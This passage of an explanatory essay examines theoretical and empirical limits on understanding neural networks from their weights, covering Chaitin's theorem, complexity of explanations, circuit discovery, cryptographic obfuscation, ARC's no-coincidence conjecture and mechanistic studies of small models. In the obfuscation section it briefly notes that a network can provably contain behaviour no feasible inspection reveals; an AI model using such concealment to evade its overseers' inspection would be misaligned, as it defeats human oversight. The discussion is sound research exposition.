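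This problem disappears if a description must work within a time limit. The unlimited observer can run every program of up to 1,000 bits for a trillion steps and ignore any that haven't finished. The uncomputability of K therefore matters mainly for descriptions that are too slow to use. A feasible observer can't do even this limited search, since there are about 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs to try.

### What nobody can prove about a particular network

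Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, turned this argument into a limit on proof. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference that are precise enough for a computer to check proofs. Suppose a theory takes N bits to write down. Consider a program that goes through all its proofs until it finds one showing that some particular string has a description length above L, and then prints that string. Its length is about

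N + log₂ L + c

where c is a constant for the search instructions. If L is larger than this, the program is too short to print such a string. So if everything provable in the theory is true, it contains no such proof for any string.

The bound is surprisingly low. Baez (2016) reports in *Surprises in Logic* that Chaitin calculated a bound of at most N + 2,359 bits for one version of LISP. A programmer Baez consulted estimated that the bound is a few kilobytes for ordinary arithmetic and a reasonable programming language.

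The weights of the language model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes. Nobody can prove from the axioms of ordinary arithmetic alone that those weights, or the function they compute, need a description longer than a few kilobytes. The same is true of the coin-toss table. One could add an axiom that the table is incompressible, but the axiom would have to contain the table. The axioms would then be about a million bits longer, and the limit on the description length they could prove necessary would rise accordingly.

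Chaitin also showed that the unlimited observer could overcome this limit if told exactly how many programs of up to n bits eventually stop. The observer could run them all until that many had stopped, and would then know that the rest never will. The outputs of the programs that stopped would give the exact description length of every string whose description length is at most n. The number takes about n bits to write down, and no algorithm can produce it for every n.

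Philosophers disagree about what Chaitin's theorem reveals about mathematics. Chaitin took the bound in his theorem to reflect the power of the axioms. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin’s Incompleteness Theorem*, showed that the bound depends on how one numbers the possible programs, and that for any given theory a contrived numbering reduces it to zero. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin’s Incompleteness Theorem*, considers a new way to defend Chaitin's claims. The consequence for networks does not depend on who is right, because it needs only an upper limit on what is provable in a reasonable language. Levin, in *Forbidden Information*, argues that informal reasoning does not offer a way around that limit, although Gödel believed it did for mathematical questions generally.

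So nobody can prove the premise that a particular large network is incompressible. A proof can show at most that the network's shortest description is longer than a few kilobytes. The premise can still be almost certain, as it is for the coin-toss table by the earlier counting argument. That argument does not apply to a language model, because its weights come from training, not coin tosses.

### Four questions about one decision

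Computational complexity theory studies the limits on feasible observers. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time method, but the question was still open in December 2026.

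*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) applies this theory to explanations of single decisions. In its example, a journal uses a program to accept or reject papers, and a rejected author wants to know why. The editor could name the smallest change that would have led to acceptance, or give a sufficient reason, such as that the program rejects every paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. The editor could also count how many papers with certain features the program accepts. The paper determines how hard it is to answer these questions, and to check a proposed reason, for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs.

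| Question | Decision tree | Single linear unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| How many inputs with these features get a yes? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

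For a coNP problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample, such as a ten-page paper that disproves a supposed reason. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if answering NP questions took no time, and #P contains the counting problems that correspond to NP problems. If P ≠ NP, none of the complete problems in the table can be solved in polynomial time.

Barceló and colleagues used the vertex cover problem to prove the first result for networks. The problem is like placing guards in a museum where every corridor joins two junctions, at least one of which must have a guard. A network can represent this with one input per junction, which is 1 if a guard stands there, and one hidden unit per corridor. Each hidden unit has a bias of 1 and a weight of −1 on the inputs for its corridor's two junctions, so its activation is 1 if neither junction has a guard and 0 otherwise. The network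 outputs yes if all the hidden activations are 0.

With no guards, the network outputs no. The minimum number of inputs to change to get a yes equals the minimum number of guards needed, which is three for five corridors in a ring. Finding this number for every possible museum is NP-complete, so finding the smallest change for every possible network is at least as hard.

Yet the museum network is transparent. Each hidden unit detects an unguarded corridor, and the output is yes when there are none. Someone could understand the network completely and still be unable to find the smallest number of guards for a large museum. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, describe an approach that counts a model as interpretable if a computer can find explanations for it efficiently. By that standard the museum network may be uninterpretable, and even decision trees fail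 when the explanation sought is a smallest sufficient reason. Barceló and colleagues are more careful, and say they do not claim to have the right definition of interpretability.

The results limit which questions a feasible observer can always answer. They matter most to someone who must know whether any input produces a certain output, because that question is NP-complete for networks too. Depth may make such questions harder. Under a further assumption from complexity theory, Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the smallest change is harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for those with six. But all four questions are hard, in the sense of the table, even for networks with a few layers.

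### Finding the neurons behind a behaviour

Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, studied a similar problem for brains. A hypothetical experimenter can silence any set of neurons in an animal and see whether the animal still performs a task. A set of neurons is sufficient if the animal can perform the task with all other neurons silenced. A set is vital if every sufficient set contains at least one of its neurons.

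Ramaswamy considers six questions, such as which sufficient set is smallest and which single neurons are vital. A neuron may not be vital even if silencing it stops the behaviour, because silencing another as well might restore it. Ramaswamy proves that no general method answers any of these questions efficiently unless P = NP, even when the experimenter knows all the wiring. Ramaswamy also says that exponentially many experiments are needed, but proving that would take a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which rules out only polynomial methods.

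Ramaswamy also points out that most of the animals neuroscientists study have more neurons than there are seconds in their lives, so even at one experiment a second, nobody could silence each neuron in turn during the animal's lifetime. Artificial networks largely avoid this limit because engineers can copy and rerun them. At 100 tests a second, silencing each of the 1.3 million neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model would take less than four hours. Silencing every pair would take about 270 years on one machine, or just over three months on a thousand, but no feasible number of machines could test every subset.

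*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) gives a similar analysis for artificial networks. Deciding whether some circuit of at most k neurons can produce the network's output on a given input without the other neurons is NP-complete. A circuit that must work on every input is harder even to check, because a single failure rules it out. Many of the problems studied stay hard even when certain features of the network or circuit are small.

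They also found useful problems that a feasible observer can solve. One is finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. To find one for a given output, the observer puts the neurons in any order, checks that the output changes when all of them are off, and then switches off only the first half. If the output stays the same, the observer also switches off half of the rest. If it changes, the observer switches half of the first group back on. Repeating this halving finds a point where switching off one more neuron changes the output. With 1.3 million neurons, this takes about 21 tests. The circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons, but the observer knows that at least one of its neurons is needed when the neurons outside the circuit are off.

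Finding the neurons that respond to one set of examples and not to another, which Adolfi and colleagues call gnostic neurons, is also tractable. An observer can run the network on all the examples and compare activations. An observer can also feasibly test whether a behaviour survives every combination of failures within a small group of neurons. A group of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, and each additional neuron doubles the number.

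### A table made from a secret key

The hardness results so far concern questions about networks that can themselves be as plain as the museum example. Cryptography provides examples of behaviour that has a short description which no observer with feasible computing power can find.

A *pseudorandom function* is a rule with a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute it easily, but to everyone else its outputs look like coin tosses. The formal definition uses a test that can obtain outputs for any inputs. In half the trials the outputs come from the rule with a random key, and in the other half they come from coin tosses. The function is pseudorandom if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the two cases with more than a negligible advantage over guessing, meaning one that shrinks faster than any fixed inverse power of the key's length.

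Suppose the engineer who built the coin-toss network makes a new table with 1,048,576 entries. This time the engineer picks a random 128-bit key, encrypts each setting of the 20 inputs with a standard cipher such as AES, and uses the first bit of the result as the answer for that setting. A program containing the cipher and the key might take 10,000 bits. That program is a description of the table, and it is about a hundred times shorter than the table.

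The unlimited observer can find the description by trying every key. A wrong key matches any one entry about half the time, so the chance that it matches 148 entries is about one in 2¹⁴⁸. There are 2¹²⁸ keys, so the chance that at least one wrong key matches all 148 is about one in a million. The full table has far more entries, so it almost certainly identifies the key.

A feasible observer cannot try every key. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years. Cryptographers believe that no method does much better against a good cipher, although one might exist. This belief is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If P = NP, finding a key that fits the table would be easy, because checking one is easy. But P ≠ NP guarantees only that some cases are hard, whereas a cipher has to be hard to break for almost every key.

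Approximate descriptions cannot be found either. Suppose an observer studied part of the table and found a rule that got 51,000 of 100,000 other entries right. For coin tosses, a rule would get about 50,000 right, give or take a few hundred, so the observer would have shown that the table was not random and thereby broken the cipher. The observer can still look up any particular answer, as in the coin-toss table.

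Experiments on memorisation may already involve tables of this kind. Researchers usually generate "random" data with software that starts from a short seed. If Allen-Zhu and Li did so for their invented birthdays and employers, millions of those facts together have a very short description, which the unlimited observer could find. The trained models still used parameters to store each fact they learned, because training did not find the seed.

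### What changes when the weights are visible

Whether seeing the weights helps an observer find the key depends on how the engineer builds the network. If the engineer stores the table in the same way as the coin tosses, the weights contain only the table. An observer who reads them will correctly conclude that the network looks up its input in a table, but will not discover how the engineer made that table.

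The engineer could also build the cipher out of neurons. A single ReLU unit can compute "and", and Barceló and colleagues show that one with a weight of −1 and a bias of 1 computes "not", so networks can implement any logic circuit. If the key is in the biases of 128 units, someone who recognises the cipher can read the key directly instead of searching for it, which would be infeasible from the outputs alone.

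The engineer might try to prevent this by scrambling the network. *Program obfuscation* means rewriting a program so that it computes the same function but reveals as little as possible about how. Ideally, an observer with feasible computing power could learn no more from the code than from trying inputs. In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method achieves this for all programs.

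In outline, the counterexample is a program with two secret strings, a and b, and two parts. The first part returns b on the input a and 0 on every other input. The second part takes any program, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b. Someone with the code can feed the first part to the second and get a 1, however scrambled the code is. Someone who can only try inputs would have to guess a secret to get a 1. A working copy of a program can therefore reveal something that its outputs do not, and no general method of scrambling can prevent this.

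A weaker kind of obfuscation seems possible in general. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* rewrites programs so that, if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no observer with feasible computing power can tell which of them a rewritten version came from. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to do this under assumptions that many cryptographers find plausible. The known constructions make programs enormously larger and slower, so they are mainly of theoretical interest.

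This kind of obfuscation hides a program's method but can leave its behaviour easy to describe. Suppose two programs of equal size check a list for the same property, one by sorting and the other by counting, like the networks of Sun and Toneva. After obfuscation, no observer with a feasible amount of computation could tell which one sorts, but anyone could still guess the property from a few examples. Theorists have also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that a network can contain behaviour that no feasible inspection reveals.

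If the cryptographic assumptions hold, these results disprove the claim that a sufficiently clever observer can always work out a network's method from its weights. They do not show that an ordinary network's method is hidden in this way.

### Worst cases and approximate answers

The complexity results are limited to worst cases. If a problem is NP-complete and P ≠ NP, every fast method fails on some networks, but one may still work on all the networks people care about. Engineers routinely solve NP-complete scheduling and circuit-design problems with thousands of variables, because real cases often have structure that a program can exploit. Barceló and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest looking for the features that make a model hard to explain in practice.

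Ramaswamy replies that the hard cases in the proof look rather simple, so we should expect circuits that do more complex things to be at least as hard. This does not follow. The circuits in such proofs are hard because someone built a difficult puzzle into them, and a circuit that does something more complicated may not contain one.

The worst-case objection is weaker against ciphers, since almost every random key gives a table whose short description is hard to find. But an engineer has to choose the cipher, so the example doesn't show whether training would produce anything similar.

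Approximate answers can be easy to find even when exact ones are not, but this depends on the kind of approximation. For example, an observer may want to know how many inputs with certain features get a yes from a network. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always estimate this number to within a small percentage of its true value. But the observer can easily estimate the share of these inputs that get a yes to within one percentage point. Testing about 38,000 of them, chosen at random, gives 99.9% confidence, however large the network is.

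The two results are compatible because an estimate accurate to within a percentage point cannot distinguish a tiny fraction from zero. If one input in 10³⁰ produces a yes, the sample will almost certainly contain no such input, and the estimate of 0% will be right to within a percentage point. But that estimate is useless to someone who needs to know whether a dangerous output is possible.

Approximation also fails for the smallest change in general, though it works in special cases. For the museum, repeatedly picking an unguarded corridor and placing a guard at each end never takes more than twice the minimum number of guards. For an arbitrary network, it may be NP-complete even to determine whether any change reverses the output. A method that always came within any fixed factor of the smallest change would have to solve that problem too.

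Adolfi and colleagues found that many of their circuit questions are hard to approximate, whether additively, multiplicatively or probabilistically. For a smallest circuit, these approximations mean accepting one that is a few neurons too large, one that is a few per cent too large, or a search that only probably succeeds. All three still require the circuit to match the network's output, whereas interpretability researchers usually seek something closer to a description that is right on 95% of typical inputs. The results do not rule out good approximate descriptions of that kind, though the table made from a secret key shows that these can also be impossible to find.

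### Whether training produces such networks

Training is itself a feasible process, which limits the hidden patterns a network can learn from examples. Suppose someone trains a network on half of the table made from the key. If the network then predicted the other half better than chance, training followed by a test would distinguish the table from coin tosses and so break the cipher. So if the cipher is secure, the network can only memorise the entries it was trained on. More generally, if a network learns a pattern from examples and can use it to predict new ones, at least one feasible process can find that pattern.

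The bias towards simple functions that Louis and colleagues found does not provide the same reassurance. The cipher and its key are a short description of the table, so a process that selected the shortest description would select them, but training does not because it cannot find them.

However, training finds a pattern only in the form of weights, and the observer wants it in a form that people can use. Obfuscated programs show that this conversion can be infeasible in general. For networks that come from ordinary training, no theorem proves that it is feasible or infeasible. The small circuits that OpenAI found in its sparse models, and the readable neurons in larger ones, are evidence that training leaves at least some patterns readable.

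Ordinary networks probably have one short description that is hard to recover. A software generator usually produces their starting weights from a short seed, and traces of those weights remain after training. If the generator were as strong as a good cipher and the seed had 128 bits, no feasible observer could tell the starting weights from truly random ones. The unlimited observer could find the seed, but knowing it would explain very little about the trained network.

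## Whether every regular behaviour has a short reason

The table made from a secret key has a short description that no feasible observer can find. A network might also behave regularly for no short reason. Suppose a network with 300 yes-or-no inputs never gives an output above 5. The reason may be simple, such as the weights in its last layer being too small to produce more. But perhaps the output happens to stay at or below 5 for each of the 2³⁰⁰ input combinations, and the only way to be sure is to check them all.

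Mathematicians tend to doubt that large regularities are accidents. Timothy Gowers has asked why his fellow mathematicians feel sure of statements they cannot prove, such as that every digit appears equally often in π. He answers that if 3 made up 11% of the digits, there would have to be a reason, and nobody sees any sign of one. The Alignment Research Center, a research group that tries to work out how networks behave from their weights, turns this attitude into a precise conjecture about circuits in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

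### A property that luck would almost never produce

A reversible circuit has as many output bits as input bits, and different inputs always give different outputs. The circuits in the conjecture have 3n bits. A random one has, for example, n² layers. Each layer divides the 3n bits at random into groups of three and applies to each group a gate picked at random from the 8! = 40,320 reversible three-bit gates.

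Let P be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* says that there is a polynomial-time program V, the verifier, which reads a circuit C and a string of advice, such that:

- for every circuit C with property P, there is advice that makes V accept, and its length is at most polynomial in the size of C
- for 99% of random circuits, no such advice exists.

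To see why P is surprising, suppose that a random circuit scrambles its inputs as thoroughly as a random shuffle would. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, since the other 2n bits are free. Each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is therefore about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 20, about a million of the 1.1 trillion inputs should give such an output, and the chance that none does is about one in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. There are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits of this kind, so we would not expect any of them to have P by chance.

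Yet some circuits do have P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with P has it for some reason of this sort, which short advice can indicate.

The reason need not be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. When the input ends in n zeros, the scrambled part has only 2ⁿ possible values, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of ending in n zeros again. On average one of them will, and the chance that none does is 1/e, or about 37%. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that have P, even though nothing else may distinguish them from those that don't. The advice can only be that the first n bits are unchanged, so V will also accept some circuits without P. The conjecture therefore allows V to be wrong about 1% of random circuits. If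 V could make no errors, any advice it accepted would be a proof of P, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt.

### What the answer would mean for opacity

If the conjecture is true, a feasible observer who receives the right advice can always recognise why a circuit has P. The observer might still be unable to find the advice, for the reasons in the previous section, or to understand it. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human, provided that an algorithm can use it. "Short" here means short compared with checking every case.

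If the conjecture is false, every verifier either misses some circuits that have P or accepts more than 1% of random ones. The unlimited observer could still confirm P by trying all the inputs, but for some circuits with this striking property, nobody could give a feasible observer a convincing reason. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) write in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that this would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that we should expect some inside AI models. That seems too strong, because a few very unusual circuits would be enough to refute the conjecture, and their existence would not show how often training produces similar ones.

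No proof or counterexample seems to have appeared by the end of 2026. The centre suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out that some circuit has P by chance. Its researcher Eric Neyman reports that in experiments, small circuits with P had very obvious structure. This is mildly encouraging, though small circuits have little room for a reason that is hard to find. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. This makes the conjecture both more useful and easier to doubt.

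Dunbar and Aaronson proposed a version for neural networks with random weights. They first had to find random networks that behave like random functions. In a deep random ReLU network, the outputs for different inputs become more alike with every layer, so it would be unsurprising for all of them to share a property. Using a standard approximation for wide networks, they showed that outputs become nearly independent if the activation function has an average output of zero when its inputs follow a standard normal distribution. Tanh meets this condition, and so does ReLU with about 0.4 subtracted from its output.

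Their network has n inputs, each −1 or 1, and n outputs, and the supposedly rare property is that no input makes every output negative. Each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making every output negative, so about 37% of random networks should have the property, as printed, by luck. No verifier can accept all of those and still reject 99% of networks. The property would be rare if it required that no input make the first half of the outputs all negative. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

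### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Random circuits are very different from trained networks. The best evidence about trained networks comes from models small enough to take apart. In the classic case, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*). The network has more than 200,000 weights and trained on only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, but it eventually answered the rest almost perfectly too.

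Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called a frequency. It stores the cosine and sine of the angle. It then combines the two numbers using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Angles wrap around by themselves, since a full turn leads back to the start. For each possible answer c, the network computes the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches 1 only when c is right. With a single frequency w, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, and a tiny error could put it first. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies, and no wrong answer scores high at all five.

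This account did not explain some activity at other frequencies. That activity was probably noise, because the network's predictions improved when Nanda and colleagues removed it from the output. The account also did not explain how the network multiplies cosines when its neurons can only add, scale and apply a ReLU. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' activations closely matched the required products, but did not derive this from the weights.

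Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found the missing reason for a close relative of this network, in which attention gives both numbers equal weight. Adding the cosines of the two angles gives

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

Each neuron shifts the angle w(a + b)/2 by its own amount φ and applies the ReLU. Its output weight for the answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). If the neurons' shifts are spread evenly around the circle, the sum over all of them approximates an integral over one full turn:

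∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is the score the network needs, multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. That factor is close to zero for some pairs, which is another reason to use several frequencies. Together the neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. The shifts of hundreds of neurons seem arbitrary, but the reason for them fits on one line.

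### How long a proof has to be

An explanation can fit a network closely without showing how much the unexplained part could reduce the network's accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used the explanation to prove that the network has at least a certain accuracy, and looked at how short the proof could be, measuring its length by the computation needed to carry it out.

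"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. If a network reads four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but each additional number multiplies the work by 64.

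A shorter proof has to use the network's mechanism. These networks have a single attention step, which gives the most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. Someone who knows this can handle many inputs together, for instance by checking only the combination of smaller numbers that would draw the most attention away from the largest. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies of different lengths. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and they usually guaranteed a lower accuracy. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account of the mechanism guaranteed a higher accuracy.

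The proof by enumeration shows whether the network is accurate but gives no reason beyond the cases themselves. A much shorter proof is evidence that there is a reason. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) applied the same test to networks that had learned other group operations, which generalise clock addition. Checking the networks using its explanation took 30% of the time of a full check and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of them. Earlier explanations of such networks had sounded convincing, but the same researchers could not derive any useful guarantee from them.

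The main obstacle Gross and colleagues met was what they call structureless errors. To shorten a proof, one replaces a matrix of weights with a simple pattern, which leaves a remainder of many small numbers that look random. The proof must allow for the worst error the remainder could cause, and these allowances build up from one matrix to the next.

Suppose that the right answer leads by a margin of 1, and that 10,000 leftover terms each add or subtract 0.001. In the worst case they add up to 10, ten times the margin, so a proof that assumes the worst case fails. If their signs are like coin tosses, the total is typically about 0.1, and the chance that it cancels the margin is less than one in 10²¹. Adding up the terms for every input could prove that the margin holds, but the proof would no longer be short.

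### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center has tested how fully it can explain some of the smallest networks studied. Its *AlgZoo* (January 2026) contains models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. One family of models finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks are recurrent, meaning they read one number at a time and update the same few hidden neurons after each.

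| Numbers in the list | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | complete |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less complete |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | partial |

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the task is to point to the smaller one. Analysing the trained network led to an ideal version whose weights are all 1 or −1. After both numbers, its hidden neurons hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The output compares these two values, so the ideal network is always right. The trained network works in nearly the same way. The centre calculated from its weights that it should be wrong about once in 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate.

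The centre judges whether such an explanation is complete by counting its "surprise" in bits. Every check of the weights that could have come out differently adds to the total. For the network with 10 weights, checking the signs and sizes of individual weights added 14 bits, comparing slopes in four regions of the input space added 4, and confirming that two pairs of slopes were nearly equal added about 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly no more than training had to put into the network to make it accurate. An explanation that needed far more bits would leave some checks succeeding by apparent coincidence, without giving the reason. The centre therefore would not accept the same region-by-region method for a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

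In the network with 432 weights, the centre could explain five of the 16 hidden neurons. One holds roughly the largest number before the latest, and another holds the amount by which the latest exceeds it. Others hold the largest number with one particular entry left out. Completing this pattern by hand gives a network with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the remaining 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections and match nothing in the hand-built one. The small mismatches in the five explained neurons also matter more further along the chain.

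The centre wrote that it would be a major breakthrough to calculate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as one can estimate it by running random examples. This difficulty is surprising because the network consists of only 432 numbers. A person could write them all on one sheet of paper and work through an example by hand in an afternoon without understanding how the network works.

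### Estimates that treat noise as noise

Unlike a proof, which has to allow for the worst case, an estimate can rest on the assumption that the leftover terms have no pattern. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied this assumption to networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They aimed to estimate a particular network's average output over random inputs without running the network on any.

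The average output of a single neuron is easy to calculate. Suppose the neuron has weights of 3 and 4 on two independent inputs, each drawn from a standard bell curve. The weighted sum then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and its average after the ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An observer who only ran examples would need about 21,000 to get within about 1% of this value.

In later layers, the sums follow a bell curve only approximately, and different neurons are slightly correlated. Wu and colleagues carry forward the averages, the correlations between pairs and, for more accuracy, measures of how three or four neurons vary together. They leave out most higher-order relationships. If K is the highest order they track and n is the number of neurons in a layer, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a high enough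 required accuracy, the best version needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs.

The main test network had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and 327,680 weights. The method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, it was better by a factor of around 1,000. With eight, tracking relationships among four neurons did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 to within 30%, whereas sampling would usually have found no examples.

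A random network with hundreds of thousands of weights can be easier to predict than a trained network with 432. The random network's average output needs no special explanation, whereas training can create the high-order relationships that the method leaves out. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The harder step is to update the estimate as training changes the weights, using advice about which relationships have begun to matter.

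Nobody has yet carried out that step for an interesting trained network. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that the centre does not fully understand any non-trivial example of identifying structure and using it in an estimate, and calls continued failure a potential "huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the centre's executive director considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than a 50% chance that finding explanations of networks is tractable.

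### A true remainder or a missed pattern

The 11 unexplained neurons may follow a pattern that nobody has noticed, or they may be accidents of the random starting weights and the order of the training examples, with no explanation shorter than the weights themselves.

Research on modular addition networks supports both views. The multiplication that Nanda and colleagues could not derive had a reason, but finding it took better mathematics. The activity at other frequencies apparently had no reason, and the network performed better without it. *Returning to ARC* argues for the first view on the grounds that people have eventually explained nearly every surprising computational result in mathematics and physics. That record probably overstates how often such results can be explained, because people tend to study problems they have some hope of solving and to remember the ones they solved.

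Some of a network's behaviour may have no short reason, because training stops when the network is good enough and nothing forces every weight into a pattern. The network with 432 weights gets nearly one list in twenty wrong, and there may be no short rule that describes which ones.

Chaitin's theorem implies that nobody can prove that a remainder longer than a few kilobytes has no pattern, so an observer who finds none can never be certain that none exists.

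For many purposes the observer does not have to decide. Suppose someone replaces the unexplained part of a network's weights with fresh random numbers of the same typical size. If the accuracy stays the same over many such replacements, the exact values were not part of the reason for it, and "the rest is noise" is a complete account of what the rest contributes. If the accuracy falls, the original values contained something that mattered. The centre has a similar idea for trained networks. It wants to describe a structured family of weights from which the actual weights look like a random draw.

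*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) divides the description length of a network's behaviour into the length of the explanation and the number of bits needed to correct it. For the coin-toss network, the explanation takes one sentence and the corrections take a million bits. Reproducing every answer requires both, but the sentence alone explains why about half the answers are yes.

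Number theory has a good example of a reason that treats unknown details as noise. Suppose each whole number has the value 1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* considers the average of these values up to 2³⁰, about a billion. If the values were unrelated coin tosses, the average would typically be within about 0.00003 of zero. The values are not random, but the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, implies that their sum grows hardly faster than the square root of the number of terms, much as it would for coin tosses. The coin-toss argument also suggests that the average approaches zero as one includes more numbers, which mathematicians have proved with fairly advanced methods.

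In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a theory of networks to work this way, predicting averages accurately rather than giving guarantees about the worst case. Lillicrap and Kording objected to such summaries on the grounds that a trained network, unlike a gas, carries traces of its past that matter. Their objection applies only to traces that affect what the observer is asking about, and the observer can find out which ones do by replacing traces with fresh noise.

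A statistical reason is weakest against someone who chooses the inputs. In the example with 10,000 leftover terms, the chance is one in 10²¹ only if the terms' signs are unrelated to each other. An attacker who can read the weights may be able to search for an input that gives most of the terms the same sign.

Luck also matters less for averages than for questions about whether something ever happens, because an accidental deviation in an average is either too small to notice or takes little computation to find. *Competing with sampling* describes a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs. If only the first ten bits affect the output, there are 1,024 cases, and if coin tosses decided them, the share of 1s would typically differ from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points. The circuit's 1-point gap then needs no reason, and an observer can find it by checking the 1,024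 cases. If all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs behaved like separate coin tosses, luck would typically move the average by less than one part in a million billion, so a 1-point gap would need a reason.

The reversible circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged has no such protection. With n = 100, an observer who knows everything about its structure may still be able to say only that it has property P with a probability of about 37%. If the scrambled part has no further pattern, a definite answer would require searching up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, which no feasible observer can do.

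## What a more capable observer gains

Some of the obstacles described so far would stop a person but not a computer, and others would stop every feasible observer. Whether more intelligence would remove a given obstacle depends on whether the observer gains working memory, speed, storage, skill at finding patterns, knowledge or better concepts. An observer that is strong in one of these is often weak in another. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies faster than any mathematician but cannot find patterns in the results.

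### Memory, speed and skill

Working memory limits how many things an observer can consider together, so an observer with more of it would face less of the opacity that Søgaard attributes to size. Suppose an observer could keep track of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token as easily as people keep track of a dozen words in a film review. The observer would then only have to work out how the neurons interact. But a larger working memory would not help with the table made from a secret key, because its entries would still look random.

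Extra speed helps less when the work grows faster with the size of the problem. A machine a million times faster could cut the 270 years needed to silence every pair of neurons in that Gemma model to under two and a half hours. The same speedup would help much less with an exhaustive check of a network's inputs. Each additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations, so a millionfold increase in speed allows only 20 more inputs. An observer who could check every combination of 40 inputs could then check every combination of 60, but not of 300.

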